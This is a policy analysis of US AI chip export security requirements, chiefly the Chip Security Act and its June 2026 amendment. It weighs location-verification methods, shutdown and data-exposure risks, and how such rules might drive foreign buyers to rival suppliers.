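# How to design AI chip security requirements so that foreign buyers do not switch suppliers

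## What chip security requirements ask for, and why a buyer might leave

Chip security requirements are conditions that the United States attaches, or may soon attach, to exports of advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips so that someone can confirm where the chips are after the sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported chips to have a means of location verification. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced in November 2026 that it will require neoclouds (cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking the identity and location of its hardware (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Foreign customers can buy from other suppliers instead, and if enough of them do, American firms lose sales and the American government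 can't track computing power that it wanted to monitor.

An AI data-centre chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. Operators mount the chips in servers, link thousands of servers together, and use them to train AI models or run them for customers. Analysts usually compare chips with Nvidia's H100, converting other chips into "H100-equivalents" by computing speed. An H100 costs about $25,000 before any black-market mark-up, based on a case in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) of 10,000 chips worth $250 million. US controls cover data-centre chips but not the graphics cards in gaming PCs, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains.

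### How US law reaches a chip after the sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules still apply after delivery, so a foreign company that re-exports a controlled chip, or passes it to another firm in the same country, is answerable under US law. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes the US government's phrase for this, "the law follows the goods". BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but an arrest requires an indictment and extradition. The chip designer and the server builder are answerable for a later resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips, although they must follow up warning signs and may not arrange to stay ignorant.

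The controls also depend on who the user is. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that an exporter needs a licence to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company's servers are elsewhere. For sales into China itself, the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, "even remotely or after the sale", according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

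Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that goes further. Exporters now need licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. They also need a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre that rents significant computing power to firms headquartered in China. This second requirement also covers later transfers and changes of use, even if the chip's current holder took no part in the original sale.

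Diversion means moving an exported chip to a country or user for which it was not authorised. A cloud company in Kuala Lumpur would divert its servers by shipping them to Shenzhen or by selling them to a barred local company. Checking only which country the chips are in would miss the local sale. Renting out chips that stay where they are is a separate matter, and the estimates of diversion below exclude it.

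### Why BIS cannot see where the chips are

Most exported AI chips are made abroad, so they never pass through an American port. They also change hands several times. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that a chip may go from designer to server manufacturer to distributor to reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. There are only a few large distributors, but Avellar and Grunewald describe the resellers below them as numerous, small and spread around the world.

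BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' disclosures and some visits abroad. Its licence applications and export filings show what exporters shipped, but not which chips are in a given building today, and the general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep inventory logs. In one case, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own survey of its sites found about 86,000. No court has ruled on what happened to the other 50,000.

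BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that the agency's resources were "spread too thin". Its enforcement arm had 299 positions and 25 officials stationed overseas, and he asked for 669 and 65 (Kessler (2026), *FY27 BIS Budget*). More inspectors would help, but they would still need a way to decide which data centres to visit. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence now monitors more than 100,000 chips, while Epoch AI's figures imply a worldwide stock of around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

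### How many chips go astray

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) treats chip diversion as indisputable but its volume as unknown. Existing estimates come from statistical models that extrapolate from known cases.

The first widely quoted estimate of AI chip smuggling came from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper modelled smuggling through shell companies, which re-export small lots bought from resellers, and through front companies, which operate as real cloud providers, buy in bulk and send on part of the hardware. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips. Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on AI, later estimated smuggling over 2024 and 2025 combined and compared its results with those of CNAS and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

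| Estimate | Period | Chips, median (90% range) | H100-equivalents, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI calculated its figure in two ways. It first totalled the publicly alleged cases, at nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted them for error and scaled them up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each might handle, which gave a median of about 700,000. The grey-market model takes its seller counts from CNAS, and ChinaTalk also built on CNAS's work, which makes the agreement less reassuring. Two cases, Megaspeed and the alleged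 scheme by employees of the server maker Supermicro, make up about nine tenths of the listed volume from diversion cases, and prosecutors have not yet proved most of the allegations in court.

The least certain number is the share of diversion that is discovered. Epoch AI assumed a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Public records alone give a far lower minimum for total diversion. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that uses such records to trace illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and considers that an understatement. Campaigners tend to leave out the ranges. For example, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backs the Chip Security Act, cites only a single figure of 140,000 chips for 2024.

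The detection rate matters for deterrence as well as for counting. BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, told Congress that the maximum civil fine is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, and asked for tougher penalties (Peters (2026), *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). A smuggler who buys $100 million of servers and resells them for 1.5 to 2 times the price, the mark-up that Epoch AI reports, makes a gross gain of $50–100 million. The maximum fine would be $200 million, so with a one-in-four chance of discovery the expected fine is $50 million, and doubling that chance would double it. This estimate leaves out prison and confiscation, and it assumes that BIS always imposes the maximum, but it shows why the agency might want chips that can help to reveal their location.

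### Five functions that people confuse

In US bills, a "chip security mechanism" is any technical or physical measure that helps show whether a chip has been diverted. People who debate these mechanisms often conflate functions that affect the chip's owner in quite different ways.

| Function | What it does | Use against diversion | What the owner may fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting identity | Proves which chip is answering | Exposes fakes and swapped serial numbers; gives no location | Little |
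| Reporting location | Shows roughly where the chip is | Flags a chip outside its authorised area | Disclosure of sites |
| Reporting workload | Reveals what the chip computes, or how much | Can point to a barred use or user | Loss of trade or state secrets |
| Geofencing | Makes the chip stop or limit itself outside a permitted area | Makes a diverted chip less useful | A false alarm that halts lawful work |
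| Remote disablement | Lets someone other than the owner stop or slow the chip from afar | Can shut off a chip known to be diverted | A shutdown for political reasons, or by a hacker |

The first three only provide information, while the last two act on the chip. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* makes the same distinction, between detecting a violation and enforcing a rule. A location report need not include anything about the work the chip is doing. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the leading proposal, which times a chip's signed reply to a server at a known place, would reveal "nothing about what's going on inside the chip".

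Some designs fit more than one category in the table. Under offline licensing, for example, a chip stops or slows down unless it periodically receives a new digital permit. Whoever issues the permits can therefore stop or slow the chip by withholding them, without sending a shutdown command. Products can also combine functions. Fleet Intelligence handles identity and location and also monitors the health of the hardware, so a customer who agrees to use it has to find out which data it sends off-site.

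Much of a buyer's suspicion comes down to three pieces of technology that sit underneath all five functions.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip, manages its power and memory, and runs beneath the operating system that the owner installs. The chip's maker can replace it after the sale. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia could add location checks to existing chips through a firmware update without much work. This would let regulators introduce the checks quickly, but a wary buyer will notice that a later update could add other functions.

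Whoever holds the signing key controls which firmware a chip will accept. The chip's maker keeps this private key, a secret number, and uses it to add a digital signature to each release. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, and rejects any firmware that fails the check. This prevents criminals from installing their own code, but it also prevents the chip's owner from doing so. A government able to compel the maker could, in principle, use the same system to get new instructions onto chips in another country, provided that the chips receive the update.

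Attestation is a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and the firmware it runs. Each chip contains its own secret key, which is separate from the maker's signing key and very hard to extract. A verifier sends the chip a random number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The chip signs the number together with a digital fingerprint of its firmware, and the verifier checks the answer against the maker's records. A valid answer does not by itself reveal the chip's location, and it cannot show that the firmware is harmless.

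### When a buyer leaves

Buyer flight means customers moving orders to another supplier, splitting orders, or delaying purchases because of conditions attached to a chip. Where they go depends on who imposed the condition. A neocloud that objects to Nvidia's own policy could buy from another American designer, but a condition in US law would apply to that designer too, leaving a supplier such as China's Huawei as the alternative. A buyer that splits its order keeps part of it American as insurance, while one that delays may only be waiting for the rules to settle. A customer can also rent computing power instead of buying chips, which may preserve the American sale but leaves another company to own the hardware and handle the paperwork.

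A simple rule captures the choice. The buyer stays while

*A* + *S* > *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + *C*

where *A* is the net advantage of the American chip over the best alternative and *S* the cost of switching, such as rewriting software and retraining staff. On the other side, *p*₁ is the chance of a shutdown and *L*₁ the loss it would cause, *p*₂ and *L*₂ are the same for exposure of data, and *C* is the cost of compliance.

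Suppose a buyer is about to place a $100 million order, enough for about 4,000 H100s. The figures that follow are invented for illustration. A shutdown would cost the buyer $200 million, more than the chips themselves, because buildings would stand idle and customers would go unserved. A serious leak would also cost $200 million.

| Case ($ million) | Advantage plus switching cost | Expected shutdown loss | Expected exposure loss | Compliance | Outcome |
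|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rival | 20 | 5% × 200 = 10 | 1% × 200 = 2 | 3 | 20 > 15: stays |
| Better rival | 12 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 12 < 15: leaves |
| Better rival, no shutdown risk | 12 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 12 > 5: stays |

The requirement is the same in the first two rows, but the rival supplier is better in the second, so the buyer switches. The buyer accepts a shutdown risk of up to 7.5% when the rival is weak, but only up to 3.5% when the rival is better.

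The probabilities in the rule are the buyer's beliefs, so a maker that never intends to disable a chip may still lose the order if the buyer cannot tell. The losses should be net of what the buyer would risk with the rival, since a Chinese supplier also answers to a government. The rule also assumes that the buyer cares only about average losses. A defence ministry or a national bank may care more about the worst case, in which every chip stops on the same day. Splitting the order equally between two suppliers can halve the largest single loss even if the average loss does not change.

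Compliance cost is the most visible term in the rule. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server seller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that properly vetted customers there now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". He also said his firm would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped get orders approved. A requirement that helps a buyer get a licence therefore also adds to the left side of the rule.

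The designer's task is to reduce the three loss terms while preserving verification value, which is how much a requirement raises both the chance that a diverted chip is noticed and the cost of hiding it. In the example, dropping remote disablement removes most of the first loss without affecting the location report. Other choices are harder because measures that make a check more reliable, such as more frequent reports or on-site inspections, can also make it more expensive or intrusive.

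The loss of foreign buyers matters even to someone indifferent to Nvidia's sales, because American requirements work only on chips that American rules reach. If a data centre uses only Huawei processors, its chips do not respond to an American server and its operator does not file an American end-use statement. The data centre also holds no diverted American chips, so the loss to enforcement is smaller than the number of lost customers suggests. But the US government knows less about where the world's computing power is, and has less to offer or withhold the next time it wants buyers to accept a condition. The buyers who leave are also unlikely to be smugglers, whose trade depends on getting American chips.

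## The case for requiring a location check and little else

Backers of the Chip Security Act believe a narrow rule can keep honest buyers and still expose diverted chips. They want exporters to be able to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country. They do not ask what the chip computes or want the check to be able to shut the chip down. Buyers would still pay for compliance and run a small risk of exposing data, but the check should add almost no risk of a shutdown.

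The Act has bipartisan support. Rep. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, leads the House bill with Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in late March 2026 (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*).

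The fullest defence of the Act is *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group. It concentrates on the latency check, which estimates a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted "landmark server". It puts the check's accuracy at about 50 miles, which is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in but not the building. The software would run separately from the customer's work, and a chip that crossed a border would keep computing as before. A 2025 paper of the same name by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, adds that a small team of software engineers built a working version on an H100 in a few weeks with off-the-shelf tools.

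Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives privately agreed that the company could track its chips, and that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

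The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also argues that a location check reveals less than existing monitoring. Operators already track each chip's power use and temperature, and power patterns can reveal when a company is training a model. This is a fair point about the amount of data, but operators choose that monitoring for their own benefit and can usually turn it off, whereas a legal requirement removes the choice and involves a foreign government.

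### What changed between May 2025 and June 2026

The first version of the bill, dated 15 May 2025 (AGORA, *Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025), was short and gave the Commerce Department wide discretion. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a much longer version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Most of the changes make the bill easier for foreign buyers to accept.

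| Subject | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Accepted methods | Any that verify location | Audits, company attestations, latency checks, or others that Commerce approves |
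| Disablement and geofencing | Commerce must study ways to alter illicitly acquired chips | Nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require them |
| Workload checks | Commerce must study them | No mention |
| New hardware | No limit | Nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require it for location checks |
| Local data laws | No mention | Draft rules must explain how to comply in countries that have them |
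| Later, stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Foreign competition | No mention | Yearly comparison with foreign chips, and a waiver |
| Who must supply data for Commerce's records | Licence holders | Anyone involved, from design to distribution |

The most important change is in what the mechanism has to establish. The 2025 bill required licence holders to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user. The amendment focuses on destinations of concern, meaning countries under a US arms embargo and any others that Commerce adds. An operator may therefore be able to comply without disclosing which site holds which chips, as long as the evidence rules out those countries.

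This narrower aim leaves a gap, because a mechanism that checks only for those countries would miss an illegal sale to a barred local company. The June amendment also weakens reporting. The text that the House committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required Commerce's final rule to make companies report chips that fail the check. The amendment only allows Commerce to include that duty.

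Buyers worried about shutdowns had good reason to dislike the 2025 bill, which would have made Commerce study "workload verification methods" and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, then require whatever it found appropriate. The amendment drops both studies and provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This clause limits only what the Act orders and does not restrict Commerce's other powers, though the Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls it an explicit ban.

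Under the hardware clause, buyers don't have to wait for redesigned chips or accept an unfamiliar component, but verification is somewhat less reliable. The Foundation for American Innovation acknowledges that software and firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof mechanisms built into the chip, but thinks such mechanisms need much more research. It still expects software checks to deter large-scale smuggling, because a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

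Data-localisation laws require certain records to stay inside a country, so an operator might be unable to obey them if American rules required it to send the same records abroad. Commerce's draft regulations would have to show how companies in such countries can comply, and allow for "novel or flexible approaches". A local body could keep the detailed records and send Commerce only a pass or fail for each chip, though the amendment does not mention this.

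Commerce must "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk" only when it develops enhanced mechanisms for later years. For the first set of mechanisms, it must consult privacy and security experts and ask the public how companies should share information securely, but it does not have to give these risks the same priority.

One change in the amendment runs against buyers' interests. Both versions of the Act allow Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip the Act covers. The 2025 version required only licence holders to supply this information, but the amendment extends the duty to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security or distribution. Commerce could leave location data with companies unless there is a problem to report, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it will, but the amendment does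 not require this.

If the amendment became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by late July 2027 and finish its rule by the end of that year. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until late 2030. Rehman, who worries about the pace of AI progress, finds these deadlines far too long. They give buyers time to see what the government intends, but a customer placing an order in early 2027 would have to either wait or commit before knowing the terms.

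### Who picks from the menu

The amendment names three kinds of mechanism and lets Commerce approve others. An auditor can visit the approved site periodically to count the chips. A company can periodically attest that all its chips are accounted for, which here means signing a statement, not cryptographic attestation. The chip can also respond to latency checks.

Backers think letting buyers choose how their chips' location is checked would accommodate customers with unusual needs. A defence ministry may keep its data centre disconnected from the internet, which rules out a latency check through an outside server, but it could still admit an auditor. A company that distrusts auditors could accept a software check instead.

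Company attestations would suit American cloud providers best, because they require an American company or its subsidiary to keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. Microsoft could probably meet that condition at its own data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian-owned neocloud that runs its own servers could not. The neocloud would have to use audits, latency checks or some other method that Commerce accepts. Its customers might then find it simpler to rent from Microsoft, which would keep their business with an American company but give the neocloud a reason to consider Huawei's chips.

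Commerce, not the buyer, would choose among the mechanisms. The amendment lets it set different mechanisms for different regions and parties according to the risk of diversion, so it could require little of a Norwegian research institute and much more of a new reseller in Singapore. This flexibility should reduce the total burden, but buyers cannot be sure of getting the option they prefer until Commerce publishes its rule.

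The option a buyer finds easiest may also be the least informative. Rehman points out that the amendment's audits are "periodic" and need not be random or at short notice, so an operator with something to hide could prepare for them.

### When Commerce could waive the requirement

Each year, Commerce would have to compare the competitiveness of foreign AI chips with that of American ones. The amendment does not require it to publish the result. If foreign chips became a serious problem, Commerce could waive any part of the Act after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, but it would first have to conclude all of the following:

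- The mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness.
- They are inconsistent with US national security interests.
- Commerce's existing export-control powers have not dealt adequately with the problems caused by a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips outside the Act.

It would also have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a "detailed quantitative analysis", but it would not need Congress's approval.

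Lost sales would not be enough. If several neoclouds in the Gulf moved half their orders to Huawei and blamed the location check, Nvidia could show a burden on competitiveness, but Commerce would still have to decide that a mechanism meant to protect national security was harming it. The condition about foreign chips looks even harder to meet. Commerce would have to show that those chips were already available in quantity and that its other powers, such as limits on foreign chips made with American tools, had failed to solve the problem. By then the Gulf companies would have installed the Huawei servers and adapted their software to them.

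The bar is high because, if a few complaints were enough to lift the requirement, every large customer would have a reason to complain, and chipmakers that disliked the rule would have a reason to help. But the waiver is a poor safeguard when buyers are only starting to leave and a lighter requirement might still change their minds. The power to vary mechanisms by region and party is more useful at that stage, because Commerce can use it without any of the findings above.

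### Easier licences in return for a check

Backers also argue that verification can win customers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that BIS must now either restrict exports broadly, which encourages other countries to look for Chinese chips, or approve more sales and accept that smugglers will get some of the chips. If BIS could see that chips stayed where they belonged, it could license sales that it would otherwise delay or refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly argues that confidence in buyers would let the United States spread its technology more aggressively.

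A faster licence can offset the cost of a check to the buyer. In the hypothetical $100 million order used earlier, a check with no shutdown risk cost the buyer $5 million in compliance and expected exposure losses. If the finished data centre would earn $2.5 million a month after running costs, getting the licence two months sooner would offset the full amount.

Six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology made the same argument in a letter to congressional leaders on 18 June 2026. Perlo quotes their prediction of "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions, greater access to new markets". These companies have a commercial interest, since a legal requirement would create demand for their services. One of them, GeoComply, already checks users' locations for Amazon Prime Video and the gambling company FanDuel. *The Chip Security Act* (2026),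 GeoComply's paper with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, predicts that location verification "would likely be the primary monitoring technique" under the Act. The letter shows that possible suppliers of the check expect it to help sales, but not whether chip buyers agree.

The same paper cites a precedent from finance. The US Treasury's sanctions office recommends that companies use geolocation data to avoid serving people in sanctioned countries, and online financial services have adapted to such checks. However, a bank that checks where a customer logs in is controlling access to its own service, whereas a chip buyer would be agreeing to checks on equipment it owns.

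The Act itself offers buyers only a possible reward. The 2025 bill's opening section mentioned "streamlined and larger shipments" for international partners. The bill also required Commerce to report, starting two years after enactment, on ways to loosen export controls for chips with the later, stronger mechanisms. The amendment omits the opening section, but it brings the report forward to 210 days and extends it to chips with any approved mechanism. Commerce must include "any recommendations" for more flexibility over which countries can receive these chips. It could recommend nothing, and BIS would not have to act on any recommendations.

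Tao Burga's proposal for conditional export controls, in the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, would tie access much more closely to security. He wrote it for the rules of early 2025, which have since changed. One exception in those rules let a company in a partly restricted country receive the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. Burga would have cut the limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with a new "High Security" certificate. A chip could qualify if the exporter and BIS could verify regularly, for example every month, that it had not moved to an ineligible country.

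A Malaysian company might not see this as a reward, since accepting the check would only preserve the access it already had. Burga chose this design so that controls would be no weaker than before if someone defeated the mechanism. He notes that the government could instead loosen its rules for secure chips. He also warns that requiring immature mechanisms on every exported chip could backfire, although he considers latency checks ready for a general requirement.

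BIS has tried something similar. Data-centre operators with National Validated End User status were approved in advance and did not need a separate licence for each shipment. According to Burga, in early 2025 BIS made that status conditional on the applicant's ability to verify that chips had stayed in the intended country, and named delay-based location checks as one possible method. This gave operators that wanted the status a direct reason to install the check, while others could still apply for ordinary licences.

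Commerce could now offer faster approval to locally owned companies in Malaysia and the four other countries covered by November's licence rule if they accept a location check. Buyers in countries where no licence is needed would gain nothing from this, yet the Act would still apply to their chips. The only way to improve the terms for them is to make the check cheaper and less intrusive.

### Where the Act stands in December 2026

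Huizenga had already drafted a version for the previous year's defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, but the Act did not become law. He offered the June 2026 amendment to the House's next defence bill, H.R. 8800. The House Rules Committee chose a structured rule for that bill, which normally means members can vote only on amendments the committee has selected.

The House passed its bill, apparently without the chip provisions. In late August the Senate's version included the Act and two related bills, and three conservative groups, including the Foundation for American Innovation, were pressing House leaders to put them in the final law (Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). This is indirect evidence that the House had left the measures out, because the groups would have had less reason to press if it had already adopted them.

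The Act was due to enter the Senate bill through a manager's amendment, a package of changes agreed by the senators in charge of the bill. *Tech* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, described the plan in mid-July, a day after Democrats blocked the start of debate because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed its own.

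Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last important approval on 3 December 2026, when he agreed to attach the three bills to the final package. House and Senate leaders had already accepted them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The other two bills are the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Shortly after Scott's approval, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a hearing that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. In May 2025 he had said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

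As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, although Bloomberg expected it within days. The White House opposed the three bills in August, and last year it backed Nvidia's lobbying to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. Faisal describes the current provision as a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which is consistent with Huizenga's list of options. That description does not show whether the negotiators kept Huizenga's limit on kill switches, his waiver or his clause on easier exports.

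## The case against any government-mandated mechanism

Chipmakers and several groups that share their concerns want Congress not to mandate any mechanism, even one that reports only location. They argue that a mandate makes American chips look government-controlled regardless of what the code does, that any added interface gives hackers a new way in, that nobody has tested the technology at scale, and that smugglers will evade it while honest buyers bear the burden. Most of their published objections predate the June 2026 amendment, so some concern provisions that Huizenga has since dropped.

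### What a mandate signals to a buyer

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade group of 80 companies (Flynn 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). In ITI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* (March 2026), Mike Flynn argues that a government order to verify where chips are would create "the impression of deepening U.S. government control". He says that buyers act on impressions, and that Chinese companies would then sell their chips as "tracking-free". Flynn calls allies' worries about American technology "unfounded", and he accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify chip locations.

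Flynn already grants that the fears are mistaken, so showing how little a location check does doesn't do much to answer him. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that a latency check needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor and doesn't reveal a chip's exact location. But a procurement officer in Jakarta who can't inspect the firmware may see the Act as a sign of what Washington will want next.

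Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has made that reading more plausible. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he intends to introduce stricter legislation in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Depending on its design, an operating licence could come close to remote disablement, because whoever grants it can also refuse it. A buyer who hears this has some reason to treat the location check as a first step towards stricter controls.

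The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expects foreign suppliers to take advantage of a government mandate. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, these suppliers, mainly in Europe and Israel, could present themselves as neutral even if their chips were no better. CSIS draws a comparison with the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or scaled back their purchases, partly because they worry about American control through the jet's software.

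The comparison shows that close allies can care about this kind of control. It is weaker evidence of how much a location check would matter, because the same governments also complained of rising costs and wanted more strategic autonomy. CSIS names no European or Israeli chip that could replace Nvidia's, and Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale. Under the buyer's rule, the signal raises the buyer's estimate of the chances of shutdown and exposure, but the buyer leaves only if it has a good enough alternative.

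The Act would also reinforce an existing impression. A Malaysian neocloud already needs an American licence to import its chips, and US law still applies to them after the sale. Flynn's examples of distrust, such as governments replacing American software with open-source programs, arose without any chip mandate. The Act would probably change minds most in countries where buyers need no licence today, because they would notice the American government's involvement for the first time.

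The June amendment may have settled one of ITI's complaints. Flynn warned that even hinting at "workload verification methods" would alarm customers, and the amendment no longer mentions them. Buyers won't know whether negotiators kept that change until the final text appears.

### A new way in for attackers

Nvidia's best-known contribution to the debate is *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. He wrote it after a Chinese regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber argues that a control built into every chip is a single point of failure, because anyone who learns to trigger it can use it against hospitals and air-traffic systems as well as smugglers. He calls it "a gift to hackers and hostile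 actors" and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

Reber argues against kill switches and secret backdoors. He doesn't discuss location checks, and he approves of monitoring software that runs "with the user's knowledge and consent". His post is therefore a strong argument against disabling chips remotely but only a weak one against a latency check the buyer knows about.

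The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group, argues that a flaw in the mechanism could also reveal where American and allied governments keep their most sensitive computers, because they use the same models of chip that Nvidia exports. Old chips would keep the flaw after their maker stopped updating them, and security teams already struggle to protect equipment that no longer receives updates. In the worst case, attackers would use the mechanism to disable American chips everywhere.

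That worst case depends largely on a shutdown function. The Center was writing about the 2025 bill, before the June amendment dropped the study of ways to alter smuggled chips. If the mechanism cannot stop a chip, an attacker has no ready-made command for doing so. The leak of locations remains a real risk. The maker could leave the check off chips that stay in the United States if it is a software update, but that would be much harder if it were a component built into every chip.

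Backers reply that the check adds little. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the check would extend the attestation feature that Nvidia already sells for confidential computing, which keeps sensitive work unreadable even to the server's operator. The Fund concludes that a software update would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities". This is probably true, but the update's code could have bugs of its own.

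How much harm a bug could do depends on what the code can access. An attacker who broke a small program that can only sign a random number would gain little beyond a rough location, while one who broke a program with wide access to the chip's firmware could do far more damage. Software experts told Reuters that location checks are possible without compromising a chip's security, The Decoder reports, but a buyer needs to know whether Nvidia has built this check that way. A data centre that has kept its chips offline would also have to open an outside connection, unless Commerce let it use an auditor instead.

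Nvidia, CSIS and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy all cite the Clipper chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency introduced it in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while letting the authorities obtain the keys. Only one commercial phone included it, and CSIS says European and Asian firms won customers by advertising rival products as more private.

The Clipper chip is a fair warning about how customers might react to a mandated mechanism. The technical parallel is weaker, because Clipper gave the government a way to listen to calls, while a latency check doesn't expose a customer's data. In 1994, AT&T researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users keep Clipper's encryption while locking the government out. The Center wrongly says this flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. Blaze's discovery is better evidence that people will evade a mandated mechanism than that strangers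 will break in through it.

### Whether the technology is ready

John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, opposed the Chip Security Act on 3 March 2026. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), he rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and said that rushing to legislate them could undermine global trust in American chips.

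The word "infeasible" was already hard to defend, because Reuters had reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, an SIA member, had built location verification and demonstrated it privately. The report, which The Standard carried as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, describes an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip is in.

Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia, which MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, supports the same conclusion. He said Nvidia's representatives assured him that the company could carry out the Act's measures. According to Newsroom America's summary of the article, that goes further than anything Nvidia had said in public. Foster said he did not ask them why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

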